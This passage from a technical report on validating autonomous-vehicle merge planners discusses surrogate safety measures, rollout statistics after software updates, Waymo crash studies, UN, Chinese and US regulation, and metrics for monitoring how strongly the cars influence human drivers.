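Such surrogate measures are also called leading indicators, because they can reveal a problem before people are hurt. The European Commission presented tests of several of these measures to a UN working group in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the tests used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a study that recorded ordinary Americans' driving. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance between vehicles scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832.

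A measure that flags 80% of crashes and 20% of normal driving would score roughly 0.883. If one stretch of driving in 100,000 ends in a crash, only about one flagged stretch in 25,000 does. The measure is therefore nearly useless for deciding whether one particular merge almost killed somebody, though it is useful for comparing thousands of merges by two versions of the software.

A team also can't estimate deaths from near misses unless it knows how many near misses occur for each death. A ratio from human drivers may not apply, because an autonomous car that responds in 0.2 seconds can follow at a distance that would be dangerous for a person. But when that car merges, the person driving behind it still needs a second or more to react. The distance behind the car is therefore the better warning sign for a planner that influences human drivers, and the team should report it separately from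 the distance in front.

Surrogate measures become less informative when the planner optimises for them, because it tends to go right up to any limit it is given. The near-miss count can then be low even though the car still startles other drivers. The team should keep at least one measure, such as how hard the driver behind brakes, out of both the reward function and the tuning process.

### Why a software change reopens the question

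The 275 million miles count as evidence only for the software version that drove them. If the fleet gets a new version every six weeks, each version drives 12.6 million miles, less than 5% of that distance. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that software changes can require new evidence, and Consumer Reports makes a similar point about keeping safety claims valid as the software changes.

How much evidence the team can keep depends on what changed. A new door lock doesn't affect merging, but a new detector for vehicles behind the car affects nearly every row of the merge table, because the planner uses those vehicles' measured speed to judge whether a driver is yielding. The effects of a change are harder to isolate in a learned planner, since retraining it to handle school buses might also change how it merges. Zhu and colleagues' planner, for example, collided more often after training that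 raised its open-loop score.

Many changes can first run in shadow mode, in which the new software computes its decisions but the old software drives. This shows where the new software would have acted differently. It can't show how other drivers would have responded to it because, as in log replay, they were reacting to what the car actually did.

The next step is to release the new version to part of the fleet. Suppose the old version makes somebody brake hard once in every 1,000 merges, and the team wants to know whether the new one doubles that rate. In 9,000 merges, the team would expect 9 cases at the old rate and 18 at double the rate. If it stops the release at 15 cases, it has about a 4% chance of stopping a version that is no worse than the old one and about a 79% chance of stopping one that doubles the rate.

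A hundred cars need 45 days to make 9,000 merges, which is longer than the six weeks between updates. A thousand cars need less than five days, but if the new version is worse, more cars will be running it when the team finds out. The team could start with 100 cars to catch large faults, then move to 1,000 to look for smaller ones. It could also release changes to the merging software less often than other updates.

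### Crash rates of driverless fleets

Waymo has published the most detailed crash comparisons for a driverless fleet. Its researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles, driven up to the end of January 2025, with human driving in similar vehicles on the same types of road in the same areas. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent for the driverless cars (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less frequent, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more frequent.

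The intersection result is too large to dismiss as chance, but Waymo's employees did the analysis and Waymo supplied the mileage. Outsiders can check the crashes more easily than the mileage, because the crash data came from reports to the US regulator. The human baseline is also uncertain because people don't report every crash to the police, which matters more for minor crashes than for serious ones.

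The distance is about a fifth of 275 million miles, so the comparison can't show whether the fleet causes fewer deaths. It also combines several software versions, and newer ones have driven since. Most importantly for merging, it covers ordinary streets, where cars don't have to join motorway traffic before a slip road ends.

Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, used liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles instead. Property damage claims were 88% lower and injury claims 92% lower than for human-driven vehicles. Claims avoid some of the problems with police reports, but they depend on who is legally responsible. If an autonomous car cuts in and the driver behind hits it, that driver may well get the blame. A planner could therefore cause more of these crashes without a matching rise in claims against the car's operator.

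Understanding AI's review of 78 Waymo crashes, many of them rear-end collisions, didn't compare the count with mileage, so it can't show whether Waymos are hit from behind more often than human-driven cars.

### School buses, roadworks and emergency scenes

Cars with a low crash rate can also fail in ways that most drivers would consider basic. Stillman reported in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* in July 2026 that Waymo had recently recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its motorway service after cars drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Crash statistics don't include a car that passes a stopped school bus when no child is crossing, even though the same failure could injure a child another time.

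In a letter of 8 July 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders (quoted by the law firm Holland & Knight, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. NHTSA called this a "functional insufficiency" and did not accept it as a rare exception.

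None of these reports lists a human-influencing planner as a cause. They are still relevant to the merge claim, because in each setting other road users behave differently from the drivers in ordinary recordings. A fire engine in the next lane won't slow down to make room. A lane closure can shorten a slip road from 150 m to 60 m, and a car at 25 m/s needs the last 39 m of that for an emergency stop, which leaves less than a second to negotiate with other drivers.

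The team should therefore not let the planner rely on other drivers yielding around emergency vehicles, school buses or temporary roadworks. This rule works only if the planner recognises these situations early enough. If it detects a lane closure 40 m before the lane ends, the car already needs full braking to stop in time, so the safety case needs evidence about detection distance as well as merging.

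### What the UN rules require

On 24 June 2026, countries at a UN vehicle forum voted for identical rules for self-driving cars under two treaties. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* explains that the 1958 treaty allows a car approved in one member country to be sold in the others without further checks. The 1998 treaty, whose members include the United States, Canada and China, has no such mutual recognition.

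The version under the 1958 treaty, Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. In a notification dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. According to electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), it provides a common framework but does not automatically approve driverless cars for public roads.

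The rules require five main things of a manufacturer:

- a safety management system, meaning procedures for keeping the car safe throughout its life, with audits
- evidence that its test environments, including simulators, are credible
- a safety case
- monitoring of the cars in service, with reports to the authorities
- a recorder in the car that stores data relevant to safety

The second requirement is probably the most demanding for a planner that influences human drivers. Sidley notes that the draft required manufacturers to understand their simulators well enough to rely on the results and to know the simulators' limits. A team that claims its merges are safe because simulated drivers braked should therefore expect to have to show that real drivers also brake.

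The rules contain few pass-or-fail tests. They rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring, according to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. The draft rules stated that the car's driving "shall not cause a collision", but Sidley found no numerical performance requirements in them. The car has to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal for each manufacturer to explain how it applies that standard, with no single method preferred.

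This flexibility lets a team choose measures that suit its planner, but it also means two manufacturers can make the same claim on very different evidence. Consumer Reports supports the general idea of comparison with a careful driver but argues that it is insufficient without objective criteria. For merging, one criterion could be the share of merges in which the driver behind has to brake harder than 3 m/s², compared with the share for careful human drivers on the same slip roads.

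The provision most relevant to influencing human drivers deals with unreasonable disruption to traffic. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a British proposal to clarify it. The proposed guidance would allow normal interactions that make other drivers adapt their speed, such as using a slip road, but it doesn't define how much slowing would be too much. UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver assistance, is more specific and sets a limit of 3 m/s².

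The new rules therefore include no dedicated test of how strongly a car influences others. In September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain also reported a more general mismatch in Regulation No. 185, where some requirements had no specific assessment provision and some assessments had no matching requirement. Countries are already discussing amendments, and a team could use its safety case to show them what a useful merging test would measure.

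### China and the United States

China's new safety standard for autonomous vehicles takes effect on 1 July 2027. The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* reports that automated systems will have to match the safety of human drivers. Manufacturers must also tell buyers about the systems' limitations and provide a way to override the systems. A car with a human backup driver must monitor whether the driver is ready to take over.

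The requirements in the Chinese ministry's announcement don't limit how much a car may influence other drivers. China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the national rule was based on the UN draft but was more detailed. A team planning to sell cars in China would need to check the standard's test procedures for merging before assuming a UN safety case was enough.

The United States voted for the UN rules but does not have to adopt them. As NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains, each member of the 1998 treaty follows its own process and can decline to adopt the rules by explaining why in writing. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States won't copy the text into its own regulations. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA investigates defects afterwards.

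NHTSA is instead working on "behavioral competencies", the things an autonomous car must be able to do. The entry in the government's regulatory agenda, published by the Office of Management and Budget, calls for objective, practicable and repeatable tests, and for metrics that predict and track safety outcomes. Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) lists the work as an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, an early stage in which the agency asks for comments before drafting a rule. Stillman reports that NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to finish the requirements before President Trump's current term ends.

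Merging is an obvious competency to test, but the test will be hard to repeat consistently. If the test driver always slows down at 1 m/s², manufacturers can tune their planners to that driver, but if the driver behaves naturally, two identical cars may get different results. NHTSA could specify several responses for the driver, including refusing to yield and speeding up, and choose among them without telling the manufacturer. It could measure how hard the test driver has to brake as well as whether the cars touch.

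Other US work is voluntary or still under way. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in July 2026 NHTSA began collecting comments on new guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, roadworks and emergency responders. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* describes a three-year, $5 million programme to develop performance standards. The Department of Transportation's national strategy of September 2026 creates no binding duties, according to Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles* (2026).

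For cars already in service, NHTSA has asked to continue its crash-reporting programme for three years with simpler requirements. Consumer Reports wants the reports to include miles driven, because crash counts alone can't show whether a fleet is safe. It also wants them to record whether the car was outside its operational design domain and whether someone was assisting it remotely. Even with these details, the data would still leave out cases where a driver brakes hard and avoids a crash.

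### What to monitor on an influencing planner

The team therefore has to collect its own data on influence. Its monitoring plan could start with these measures and adjust the limits to local roads:

| Measure | How to count it | What an increase may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking by others | Merges in which the driver behind brakes harder than 3 m/s², per 1,000 merges | The planner claims gaps that are too small |
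| Refused gaps | Attempts in which the driver holds their speed or closes the gap, compared with the number predicted | The driver model expects too much yielding |
| Near misses | Merges with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds, including abandoned ones | The car withdraws too late |
| Being struck from behind | Every contact, however minor, with a record of what the car did in the previous 10 seconds | The car cuts in late or brakes unexpectedly |
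| Drift in responses | Average braking by drivers behind in comparable merges, month by month | People have learned what the car will do |

Some drivers brake near slip roads whoever is merging, so the team needs a comparison, such as how often people brake equally hard when human-driven cars merge at the same place and time of day. The autonomous car's own sensors may not detect anything beyond the vehicle directly behind, so roadside cameras at a few slip roads would help show whether drivers further back are braking even harder.

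Counting how often drivers refuse to yield gives an early check on the driver model. If the planner predicts a 90% chance of yielding in each of 10,000 attempts, drivers should refuse 1,000 times, give or take 60. If they refuse 1,400 times, the model is clearly wrong, even if the car withdrew safely every time. The team should investigate before the car meets a driver who refuses later than usual.

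A drop in refusals can be a bad sign. The planner may have stopped trying to merge in front of anyone who looks unlikely to yield, or drivers may be yielding because they are afraid of the car. To tell these apart, the team should also record the gaps the car didn't attempt and how hard people braked when they yielded.

Drift matters because people adapt to the way a car drives, as the repeated-encounter experiments showed. In the slip-road merge, if the average response falls from 1 m/s² to 0.8 m/s², the wait for the gap grows from about 4.5 seconds to 5, and at 0.6 m/s² it is nearly 5.8 seconds. The car has only 6 seconds before the slip road ends, so a modest change in behaviour can use up almost all of the margin before it causes a crash.

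A large fleet can detect a change like this quickly. If drivers' braking has a standard deviation of 1 m/s², comparing about 1,240 merges from each of two months gives an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.1 m/s² in the average. The merges have to be comparable, but a winter month will differ from a summer one, and a fleet that has expanded into a new city will meet drivers who have never seen the cars before. Following the same slip roads over time removes some of these differences.

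Marking the cars could change people's responses too. Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* describes a US proposal to standardise optional cyan lamps that show when a car is driving itself. One member of the public objected that drivers might take advantage of a car they expect to be cautious, by cutting in front of it or forcing it to yield. No data supports this prediction yet, but a team can test it by putting lamps on half its cars in one city and comparing refused gaps between marked and unmarked cars. Until then, it shouldn't assume that a model of how drivers respond to unmarked cars also works for marked ones.

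The team has to decide in advance what happens when a measure passes its limit, and who can order it. The mildest response is to restrict the planner to merging into gaps that are already large enough, so that no other driver has to yield. On a short slip road, this could leave cars waiting at the end with traffic passing at 25 m/s, so the team also needs a way to remove such roads from the cars' routes immediately.

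A fault in shared software can affect every car at once. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission has proposed that the UN rules include an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures. For a planner that influences human drivers, the plan should let the team switch off the planner's reliance on other drivers yielding without stopping the cars where they are. The team should practise this before release, with some cars already on a slip road when the order to switch off arrives.
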